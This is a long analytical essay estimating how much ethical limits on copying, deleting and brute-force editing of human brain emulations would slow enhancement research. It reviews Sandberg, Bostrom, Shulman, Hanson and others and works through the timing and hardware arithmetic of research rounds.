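# How Much Ethical Limits Would Slow Research on Enhancing Brain Emulations

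## Brain emulations and what it would mean to enhance them

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction writers call the idea "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard technical treatment, grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and sets out a roadmap. Technicians would scan the structure of one brain in fine detail, programmers would turn the scan into a model of its neurons and connections, and a computer would run the model. If this worked, the running program would behave in essentially the same way as the original brain.

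Researchers could try to improve a brain emulation by copying it, changing the copies, keeping the ones that did better and repeating the process with those. But each copy might be a person, in which case running thousands of them and deleting the ones that did worse seems morally much worse than ordinary software testing. The question is how much longer the work would take if researchers followed ethical limits.

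A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate that person's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

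Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize that building an emulation does not require understanding the brain as a whole, only a complete list of its parts, their connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Much of the later argument depends on this hypothesis. If it is right, a team could have a working emulation of a woman without knowing which changes would make her smarter. The team would have to find out by experimenting on people, which ethical limits restrict. If neuroscientists could tell in advance what to change, a ban on mass copying would slow the research very little.

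### What software allows

An emulation differs from a biological research subject in that its operators can copy, save, pause and edit it and, given the hardware, run it faster than a human brain.

Copying is the largest departure from ordinary life. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a human child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run it. Copying also gives researchers a nearly perfect control group. A researcher could make two identical copies of one person, edit one and leave the other alone. Any large difference that followed would probably come from the edit. The brain is noisy and perhaps chaotic, however, so even two unedited copies would diverge, and a careful experimenter would want several edited and several unedited copies.

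Saving an emulation means storing its full state at a given moment so that researchers can return to it after a failed edit, an option brain surgeons don't have. Pausing an emulation also keeps its state in storage, but doesn't return it to an earlier one, and the person would presumably notice nothing. Small gains in speed also add up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

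### What an enhancement would change

An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's software, and a variant is a copy with an edit. The most familiar edits imitate what medicine and genetics already do to brains. A programmer would mimic a drug by altering how the model's receptors respond, without risking harm to a liver or heart. She would mimic surgery by removing or adding connections, and could later undo the change. She would mimic a genetic difference by changing the properties of every simulated cell that the gene affects.

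There is decent reason to think that small changes of this kind would have some effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay by the user djbinder on the forum LessWrong, gives examples: common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style. These examples show that the mind is sensitive to small changes, but not that such changes would improve it.

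Other edits aim at particular abilities:

- **Working memory.** Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory, so that a mind could follow more trains of thought at once. He cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. That is thin support for adding neurons to the model of an adult who grew up without them.
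- **Attention and stamina.** Programmers might edit out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Sotala also describes a cruder method, which is to save the person while she is rested and, once she tires, delete her and start the rested copy again. This changes nothing about her brain, and it works only if deletion is acceptable.
- **Sleep.** Removing drowsiness would not remove the need for sleep. Sleep loss badly impairs the consolidation of memories, so a useful edit would have to get that work done while the person was awake.
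- **Learning speed.** Here the edit would alter the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken with experience.

Sotala also considers more distant possibilities, such as whole new mental modules that could give an emulation a sense for computer code like the one vision gives for objects. He describes how a harmful edit could go unnoticed. An emulation grieving for dead friends might relieve the stress by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive, and afterwards have no wish to undo the change. This variant would pass a test that measured only memory and problem-solving. Any serious program would also have to examine beliefs and motives, and follow variants long enough to detect changes in them.

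### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the five species on which most of the relevant work has been done. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. The table shows where this work stood in late 2025 and includes the fly map formally published in 2026.

| Species | Wiring map | Recording of living neurons | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, for about 300 neurons; roughly ten datasets | About half of the neurons | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
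| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged; tracing and correction under way | About 80% of the brain | Control of eye position; swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | Complete, for a female brain and a male brain with nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Up to about a million neurons in the cortex | Pieces of cortex |
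| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small samples from patients | Human-scale test runs with estimated wiring |

The fruit fly is the most instructive case because its map is complete and its models are the ones people have called uploads. In September 2026, an international consortium published the full wiring of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though artificial intelligence did much of the tracing.

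In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the earlier map of a female fly's brain into a simulation by adding very simple rules for how its neurons behave. Each model neuron accumulates input, leaks some of it away, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by a single constant for the entire brain, which the team fitted by trial and error (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A real fly also extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar.

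The model also predicted which neurons in between should matter. Experimenters tested this by activating those neurons with light in living flies, and some of the predictions held while others failed, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", 2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. That is a good result for such a crude model, but the model is far from reproducing a whole fly. Schons, a leading contributor to the 2025 survey, notes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the modellers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn.

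In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The brain model came from the 2024 paper. Eon added the link between brain and body, which The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported at the time that the company had not released. Without that link, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring and how much from the engineering around it. In September the male connectome prompted more demonstrations, in which fly brains apparently played video games. Mineault examined those whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the best-known one conceded that it had learned a single music track and did not carry over to others.

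A human emulation still lacks a scan of the whole brain and the data to set the model's parameters. The largest human sample covers about a millionth of the brain, and images of the whole at the necessary resolution would fill more than two zettabytes, over two thousand times what a mouse brain needs. A connectome gives the number of contacts between two cells but omits the exact strength and delay of each. Even in the worm, when researchers measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

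The third gap matters most for enhancement. Real brains rewire themselves as they learn, but nearly all current models keep their connections fixed. djbinder argues that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Editing its learning speed would therefore have no effect. If a model did include rules for learning but got them slightly wrong, the emulation would probably resemble the original person after long exposure to some drug. Researchers would then be unsure whether an edit that seemed to help had enhanced the emulation or only corrected an error in the model.

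Simulating enough neurons is the lesser obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion, as many as a human brain has, though at 1/120th of natural speed and for only about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, but says that no existing model of any species contains all the components he considers necessary.

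### The slowdown factor

Suppose two programs start on the same day with the same hardware and the same knowledge, and both aim at the same improvement, say a given gain in working memory. One copies, edits and deletes emulations as it likes. The other observes ethical limits. The slowdown factor is the second program's time divided by the first's:

slowdown factor = time under ethical limits ÷ time without them

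If the constrained program takes three years and the unrestricted one takes two, the factor is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A factor of 1 would mean that the limits cause no delay. In principle the factor cannot be lower than 1, because the unrestricted program can use any careful method that the constrained one uses. In practice it might be lower if the unrestricted program is careless.

The factor is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how long either program takes. A factor of 1.5 means a delay of one year if the unrestricted program takes two years, and ten years if it takes twenty.

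Nobody can measure the slowdown directly, because neither program exists and there is no human emulation on which to try even one round of edits. Fly models are no substitute, since they cannot yet learn and raise few of the moral questions that would slow a human program. The literature doesn't seem to contain a numerical estimate either. Of its two main surveys, the 2007 workshop set ethics aside to concentrate on the science, and the 2025 report excludes ethical and social questions. The alternative is to estimate three things separately: how long one cycle of editing and testing takes, how much a thousandfold increase in variants speeds up a search, and how much of the loss better methods can recover. Research already conducted under ethical limits can then serve as a check on the total.

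### Whether anyone would run such a program

None of this may matter if djbinder is right that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI. The first reason is timing. Human emulation looks decades away, while djbinder expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the range of cognitive work people do, within twenty years and probably within ten. Even with superintelligent help, the first emulation would take at least another six months and more likely over a year, because cultured neurons need time to mature, tissue needs chemical preparation, and someone would have to validate the method on a mouse before risking a human brain.

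On djbinder's figures, an hour of an emulated professional's work would cost 40 to 200 times what the living professional charges, and AI would cost even less than the living professional. Evolution shaped the brain under biological constraints that engineers don't face, and a faithful copy would inherit the resulting inefficiencies.

The essay also objects to enhancement specifically, arguing that minor chemical changes already alter personality and that making someone substantially smarter is a much larger intervention. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose designers control its architecture. Developers would choose emulations only if everyone refrained from building better AI. djbinder roughly guesses a 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and governments also agree on such a moratorium.

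The timing argument is the strongest part, and Schons's own forecast of decades fits it. The cost figures deserve less weight. They depend on how far programmers can compress the model, which nobody knows, and djbinder says the appendices with the detailed hardware accounting are mostly the work of the language model Claude. Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to emulations as cheap labour or as a route to safe superintelligence. People might run an enhancement program for other reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies and human enhancement among the attractions of the technology, and someone who already lived as an emulation might want a better memory.

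The slowdown question is therefore how much ethical limits would slow such a program if someone ran it, regardless of how likely that is. djbinder's timing still affects the answer. If powerful AI comes first, both the restricted and unrestricted programs could use it to predict which edits are worth trying. The better those predictions are, the less the unrestricted program gains from its freedom to try everything.

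## Choosing the two programs to compare

The slowdown factor depends heavily on what each of the two programs is allowed to do. Comparing a program that has unlimited computers with one limited to a single cautious experiment could give almost any factor. Existing work provides a starting point for defining the programs. One short paper describes the unrestricted program fairly precisely, and philosophers have written a good deal about what would be wrong with running it.

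### Breeding better copies

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes the unrestricted program in a single paragraph. The paper is mainly about which emulations would win in a competitive labour market. Shulman argues that the winners would be "superorganisms", groups of related copies in which each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. One advantage of such a group is that it could experiment on its own members.

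The experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation and teach them by different methods. They would then test all the copies, use the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free up hardware. A round is one cycle of designing changes, running variants, testing them and choosing what to build on. Shulman extends the idea to edits that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. In discussing these edits, he makes two claims that matter for the slowdown.

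He expects most edits to leave the subject cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and only some to increase productivity. He gives no figure for "most" and no evidence, but it would be surprising if random changes to a working brain usually improved it. The rarer the good edits are, the more a program gains by trying thousands at once. But if he is right, the search would also do serious moral harm, since most of the people it creates would be damaged.

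Shulman also says that the ability to delete failed experiments and give their computing power to new ones would be "essential". Deleting a failed experiment stops the run, which frees processors, and erases the file, which frees storage. But his argument depends only on freeing the processors. A program that paused its failures and kept them on disk could start new variants just as quickly, though it would need more storage.

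Some enhancement methods would work only on the person they were developed on, while others would transfer to unrelated emulations. If a program develops all its edits on one template, they may suit only that person, and enhancing many people would then require repeating the search for each of them. The comparison is fair only if both programs have the same goal, whether that is to improve one person or to find a method that works on many.

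The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which objects to the single template but disputes neither claim. Hanson argues that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks back into one mind, and that the copy with the best average score may be much worse at each task than the specialist in it. If he is right, a program that kept only the overall winner of each round would throw away useful improvements, and a sensible unrestricted program would keep several lines going.

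Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would cheaply deliver most of the gains from coordination without selfless copies. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life, including the terms on which it ends, before anyone makes the copy. Some people might accept such terms calmly. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. However, the emulation signs the contract before the edit, and the edited copy may see the terms differently.

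### Whether blind search would work

Hanson had already argued about a similar program in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and some of the comments.

Hanson expected the first working emulation to be very expensive to run. Its owners would then try "multitudes of ways to cut corners", checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He predicted that they would easily find savings of several orders of magnitude, but that further savings would quickly become hard to find. A few insights might bring large gains, but most gains would come from many small improvements.

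Yudkowsky called this a completely unethical process, and complained that an economist should at least mention when a corporate plan involves torture and murder. He also doubted that it would work. Saying that developers could make an emulated bird several orders of magnitude more efficient without understanding how it works is a much stronger claim, he wrote, than saying they could emulate a whole bird. He suggested that developers would need to understand the software well enough to write an AI from scratch to achieve gains of that size. He added that any technology that could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them.

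Hanson answered that he did not find it obviously unethical to try shortcuts on a willing volunteer or on oneself. He added that he had measured the savings against a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

That answer largely meets the technical objection, but only for efficiency. A team stripping out needless detail can check that the emulation still behaves as it did before without knowing why the brain works. Enhancement changes how the person thinks, so there is no original to compare the result with. Hanson said in the same discussion that learning to modify human nature substantially would take some time. His "several orders of magnitude" is therefore a forecast about how much computing power a mind needs, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict how much smarter the mind could become.

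His ethical answer is weaker. A volunteer's consent addresses the objection that the experimenters are forcing someone to take part, but a variant who turns out insane suffers just as much whether or not her original volunteered.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon takes a position somewhere between those of the two men. She compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that a change in one place breaks something in another. But she argues that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that researchers could do the same, with the advantage that they could copy a successful version across all their hardware at once. This is a good argument that blind search can work, but a much weaker guide to how long it would take, because evolution had enormous populations and millions of years.

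Salamon also warns that once researchers start editing, the brains "can become inhuman fast". A test that measured only memory would miss that change.

### What ethics would restrict

The unrestricted program has four freedoms that an ordinary research program on human subjects lacks. It can copy people without asking, run large numbers of variants in parallel, delete the failures, and search by brute force, which means trying edits without a particular reason to expect them to help. The case for restricting any of these freedoms depends on the assumption that emulations have moral claims.

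Nobody can prove that an emulation would have the mental properties of the original brain. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) therefore proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers judge the treatment of a virtual animal by how they ought to treat the real one. Gizmodo reported his more general advice to assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. For a human emulation, this means treating it as a person from the first run. If this assumption is wrong, the limits will have slowed research unnecessarily, but wrongly denying that emulations are people could lead to the abuse of thousands of people.

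In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad describe Emma, an emulation that a fictional company makes from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company spends about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years, shaping her goals before it lets any customer use her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her. The first is creating her at all, since it does so for its own purposes and can foresee that it will harm her in ways that mainly benefit others. Much the same is true when researchers make a variant to see what an edit does, and a program that makes thousands of variants repeats the wrong thousands of times.

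An important difference between the two cases is whether there is anyone to ask for permission at the start. Shulman's program begins with a copy of one sane adult, who could be asked. Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains, and she needs the equivalent of several million years of processing to reach states resembling dreams or psychosis, then about another million years to think coherently.

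Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, explains why her permission would not settle the matter. He starts by defining one person as vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulation needs hardware, electricity and protection from tampering, and its operators control all of these. Chomanski compares its position to a very small child's, except that the emulation has an adult's mind and may stay in this position for its whole existence. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, and says it falls if the emulation can turn to several independent hosts or if rules limit what any one host may do. He concludes that institutions matter more here than the good character of individual researchers, and he prefers several competing protectors to a single central one.

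Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reach a similar view of consent in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Shulman had described the unrestricted program thirteen years earlier. They tentatively propose that nobody should use a mind capable of informed consent for work without that consent, but they add that consent does not reliably protect the mind. Someone could engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant person could copy herself until she made up a huge exploited underclass. People running an enhancement program would be tempted to use such copying, since the easiest way to find 10,000 volunteers is to find one and copy her.

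**Running variants in parallel.** If two copies suffer in exactly the same way, it isn't obvious whether there is twice as much suffering. Bostrom argues in an earlier paper that there is, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the rival view Unification, which holds that two brains in identical states share one experience. If Unification were true, a team could copy a brain in severe pain as often as it liked without adding any pain. Bostrom finds it absurd that torture would become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. He also points out that in an infinite universe every possible brain state almost certainly exists already, so if Unification were true, nobody could ever cause any pain.

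The argument is convincing, but an enhancement program doesn't depend on it. Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike. Variants with different edits are in different states, so their suffering adds up on either view. Exact duplicates with identical inputs would share a state, but they would also produce identical test results, so researchers would have no reason to run them.

Even short runs could add up to a lot of distress. If 10,000 variants ran for one day and half of them were in distress throughout, they would suffer for a total of 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years. The program could not make up for this by giving the successful variants wonderful lives. Bradley and Saad point out that a generous gift to a stranger does not repair a theft from you, and likewise those lives would not compensate the variants that suffered.

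**Deletion.** In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death usually combines possible suffering with the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation can also suffer what he calls a partial death, in which she is destroyed but restored from a backup, losing only her memories since the backup was made. Deleting an unedited copy after an hour looks like a partial death. Deleting a variant who has lived with an edit for a year looks much worse, because the backup from before the edit would restore her original but not the person she had become. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's paper from its publisher, lists among the ethical problems what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running.

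Careful testing makes this problem worse, because the longer a program monitors its variants for harmful changes, the more each variant has to lose.

The obvious alternative is to store the failures, but Bradley and Saad are skeptical. They ask when the company should save a backup and what would prevent someone from destroying it later. They also argue that saving more copies reduces the risk of wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation. That objection is weaker against a program that stores variants it has already created. Their worry about later destruction is fair, though, because a stored person has only a promise that somebody will keep the disk and perhaps one day repair and restart her.

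**Brute-force search.** Bradley and Saad list confusion and mental impairment among the ways the company makes Emma suffer. If Shulman is right that most edits impair the subject, a blind search routinely produces such states. Researchers could monitor for brain states that indicate pain in ordinary humans, but an edited brain may enter states that no human brain has ever been in. Switching off pain altogether would probably damage other abilities. The company also has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, even if the suffering continues.

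Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard possible only in software, in which an earlier saved state of the same mind reviews an edit's effects and approves or vetoes it. This would help with the grieving emulation who gives herself a comforting delusion and then doesn't want to undo it. Her earlier self would still know that her friends are dead and could veto the edit.

### Three levels of limits

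The objections differ in how much they would forbid, and people who accept them all could still disagree about what a program may do in practice. This report therefore compares the unrestricted program with three constrained ones. Each constrained program adds rules to those of the program above it in the table.

| Limits | Rules | Free copying | Mass parallel variants | Deletion | Brute-force search |
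|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Light | Consent; no severe suffering; researchers store failures | Given up | Kept | Given up | Mostly kept |
| Moderate | Also a cap on the number of variants, with monitoring and stopping rules | Given up | Given up | Given up | Kept only on a small scale |
| Strict | Also no edit on a person without prior evidence of benefit | Given up | Given up | Given up | Given up |

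The rule against severe suffering is workable if it means that researchers do not run an edit they expect to cause severe suffering, and that they pause any run in which severe suffering appears. Requiring a guarantee that no variant would ever suffer severely would forbid every edit with unknown effects, which would turn the light limits into the strict ones. Under the workable reading, the light limits rule out only the most obviously dangerous part of a brute-force search, and a consenting person could still have thousands of variants running at once.

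Moderate limits address Chomanski's point about discretion and the way suffering adds up across variants. The cap restricts how many people a bad round can hurt. Outside monitors and stopping rules written in advance take some decisions away from the team that wants the results. Researchers may still try an edit on a hunch, but they can't try everything with only a few variants.

Under strict limits, researchers need some evidence for an edit before they try it on an emulation, much as doctors are ordinarily expected to have some evidence for a new treatment before they give it to a patient. The evidence might come from a surrogate, a cheaper system that is not a person and that researchers use to predict what an edit would do to an emulation.

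Even the strict limits might not satisfy Bradley and Saad, who think that developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved the ethical problems. A complete ban would make the slowdown factor infinite, which doesn't help anyone choose between less drastic rules. Bradley and Saad also consider an excuse the company might offer, that ethical treatment would cause delays and let less scrupulous rivals take the market. They reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling if every company acts on it. The excuse is also much weaker if the company would lose a month than if it would lose ten years.

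### Hardware, tools and the finish line

The two programs need to have the same hardware budget. A hardware unit is the computing capacity that runs one emulation at human speed. Suppose, for illustration, that each program has 10,000 units. The unrestricted program can then run 10,000 variants at once at human speed, so testing a million variants for a day each would take 100 days. Running all million at once would require a hundred times as much hardware as the constrained program has. Assuming unlimited hardware would also conflict with Shulman's claim about deletion, because the unrestricted program would have no need to free any hardware.

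If a living professional charges $100 an hour, running 10,000 variants would cost $40 million to $200 million an hour at djbinder's multiple of 40 to 200. If developers first found a thousandfold saving of the kind Hanson expected, the cost would fall to $40,000 to $200,000 an hour. The timing of that discovery could easily distort the comparison, so both programs should start with the same version of the emulation software, at the same running cost.

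The opposite error is to leave out tools that the constrained program is allowed to use. Suppose the moderate limits cap it at ten variants. At human speed, these use ten of its 10,000 hardware units, and a comparison that leaves the other 9,990 idle exaggerates the slowdown. Even without mass copying or deletion, the program could run the variants faster, as far as the software permits, or use the spare capacity for surrogates and for analysing what happened inside each brain. With consent, it could also use an unedited copy as a control and save a variant's state before every change.

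The unrestricted program is also allowed to use the same tools. If it tried edits at random while the restricted program used surrogates to predict the best ones, the factor would come out too low, and the difference would reflect bad management more than ethics. A competent unrestricted program uses surrogates whenever they take fewer resources than running another thousand people.

Both programs must also reach the same endpoint. The constrained program watches its subjects closely and would probably notice a delusion or a lost attachment. The unrestricted program might skip those checks and announce a gain in working memory months earlier. Neither program counts as finished until it produces someone who has the gain, is sane, and still has the values and attachments she would want to keep.

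## Timing one round of research

The time that either program takes is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round:

total time = number of rounds × (design and analysis + subjective test time ÷ running speed + review)

Subjective test time is the time a variant experiences during a test. A variant running at ten times human speed experiences ten days in one calendar day, so dividing subjective time by running speed gives calendar time. Review is the time ethics committees or outside monitors need before the work can continue, which is zero for the unrestricted program.

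Ethical limits would probably have their largest effect on the number of rounds, since a program that tries fewer edits in each round finds fewer good ones and so needs more rounds. They also add review, and strict limits lengthen the design stage because they require evidence that takes time to gather. They shouldn't change the subjective test time, because restricted and unrestricted programs have to reach the same endpoint. None of the limits restricts running speed, so a capped program that uses its spare hardware to run emulations faster might have shorter rounds than an unrestricted one, not counting review.

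### A 50-day round

The inputs of the running example are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, not forecasts. Each program again has 10,000 hardware units. The unrestricted program runs 1,000 variants at 10 times human speed, which uses all of its hardware if running a mind ten times faster takes ten times the computing capacity. Its researchers spend 20 days per round on designing edits and analysing results. Each test lasts 300 subjective days, or 30 calendar days. A round therefore takes

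20 + 300 ÷ 10 + 0 = 50 days

and the program completes about seven rounds a year.

Ten times human speed is an optimistic assumption for an early emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom think the first ones will probably run close to real time. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, and at that rate a 300-day test would take almost a century.

Faster tests would shorten the round, but only up to a point. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, says that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the whole. If a share p of the job goes s times faster, the whole job goes

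1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. Testing takes 30 of the 50 days, so p is 0.6. Doubling the speed of the tests cuts the round to 35 days, a gain of a factor of 1.4. Even instant tests would leave the 20 days of design and analysis, so rounds could be at most 2.5 times faster.

The 20 days of design and analysis might shrink too. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time, while theoretical mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. He also points out that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that thinking limits them more than equipment does. Enhancement research on emulations looks closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because the subjects are software and the researchers could be as well. Twenty emulated researchers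 working at ten times human speed would use only 200 hardware units. If they did all the design and analysis, the 20 days would become 2 and the round would take 32 days. Instant tests could then make the round 16 times faster, instead of 2.5 times. The example keeps the 20 days because it doesn't assume that anyone has emulated a good team of neuroscientists by the first round.

### How long to watch an edited mind

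The 300 days are harder to justify than the other inputs. Someone can take a memory test the same afternoon they receive an edit, but ordinary medicine gives good reasons not to trust such an early result.

Antidepressants act on brain chemistry within hours, but mood usually takes several weeks to improve. Antipsychotics can cause tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that typically appears after months or years on the drug and may persist after treatment ends. Deep brain stimulation, which sends current through implanted electrodes, often calms a tremor almost at once, but its benefit in dystonia, a disorder of muscle contractions, can take weeks or months to build. Cognitive training improves performance on the practised task within weeks, but finding out whether people also improve at other tasks, and whether the gains last, takes much longer.

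A period of 300 days would catch most effects that develop over weeks or months, but it would miss some cases, such as tardive dyskinesia. Watching for three subjective years would take 110 calendar days at ten times human speed and lengthen the round to 130 days.

Much of this delay seems to come from the brain adapting to a change. An accurate emulation would adapt just as slowly in subjective time, even though an edit to its software takes effect immediately.

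Proposals for validating emulations give more detail on what to test than on how long to test. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest a large battery of tests. Some would compare patterns of firing in the network. Others would be standard psychological tasks, such as recalling which letter appeared several steps back in a sequence, or naming the ink colour of a word for a different colour. The battery would also test personal memories and skills from the person's own profession. Linssen and Koene don't set an observation period, and they say it is unclear which scores would be good enough.

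Linssen and Koene warn that no short test can cover all the processes that make up a brain, which run from under a millisecond to learning over years. They also warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity might damage it. If so, a variant might deteriorate after 200 days for reasons unrelated to the edit, and researchers would need to run unedited copies for just as long to tell the difference. Linssen and Koene designed their battery to check whether an emulation matches its original, so a high score means a good copy. An enhancement program would have to decide which scores should rise and which should stay the same.

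Running more copies does not shorten the wait for delayed harms to appear. Watching a thousand variants for one day gives a thousand days of data, but all of it covers the first day, so it cannot reveal a harm that appears on day 200. Extra copies do help detect rare harms. The limit on detecting delayed ones is what Yudkowsky calls "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Running the variants faster increases it.

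A program could also take a risk by using short tests in most rounds and saving the long one for the end. With 30-day tests, which take three calendar days each, ten rounds would take 230 days. A full 300-day test of the final candidate would bring the total to 260 days, compared with 500 for ten complete rounds. But if the final test revealed harm from an edit in round two, the researchers might have to go back to a saved copy from round one and repeat nearly everything. If Shulman is right that most edits do damage, this risk looks unwise unless most of the damage shows early.

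### Trading copies for speed

With a fixed amount of hardware, a research program can run many variants slowly or a few quickly. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 units of hardware if the amount each variant needs is exactly proportional to its speed.

| Variants at once | Speed (times human) | Test, calendar days | Round, days | Variants tested per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 320 | about 11,400 |
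| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 50 | about 7,300 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 23 | about 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 20.3 | about 180 |

A constrained program capped at ten variants tests a hundredth as many per round as the unrestricted program, but if it used all its hardware for speed, it would finish each round almost two and a half times as fast. It can get most of that benefit with a tenth of the hardware. Ten variants at 100 times human speed use 1,000 units and finish a round in 23 days, which leaves 9,000 units for surrogates and analysis. Running them ten times faster would take all of those remaining units and save less than three days.

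The unrestricted program can choose any row, and the best one depends on how much the extra variants improve the search. But running everyone at human speed is probably a mistake. The program would test about 1.6 times as many variants per year as in the second row, but it could build on what it had learned only once a year.

Speeding up an emulation also takes less memory than running more copies. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same memory, since there is still only one brain to store. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fairly simple model of a human brain, with spiking neurons and their connections, needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. At that size, ten variants would need 80,000 terabytes and 10,000 variants would need 80 million.

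### Whether cost stays proportional to speed

The table depends on Robin Hanson's claim in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed. He expects this to hold probably within at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he explains that the brain does an enormous number of slow things at once and electronics is far faster than neurons, so engineers can speed up each part a lot before they reach the limits of the hardware. Above that range, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and that increase grows without limit as the emulation approaches some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

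The figure of a million comes from the book's chapter *Scales*. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits can switch about ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching cycles to compute each firing, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. The chapter adds that expensive energy or cooling could lower the limit. This is an argument about what physics allows, and nobody has written such a program.

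Simulations of small pieces of brain offer a partial test. The usual benchmark is a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran it on ordinary processors. Speed rose at least in proportion to the number of processor cores, up to 64. But adding a second machine made the simulation only about a fifth to a quarter faster, and the energy used for each signal between neurons rose by 45%. Simulations of other networks also sped up less than proportionally. *Scaling to 1024 software processes and hardware cores of the distributed simulation* (2015) reports that using 96 times as many cores made two simulations 67 and 54 times faster.

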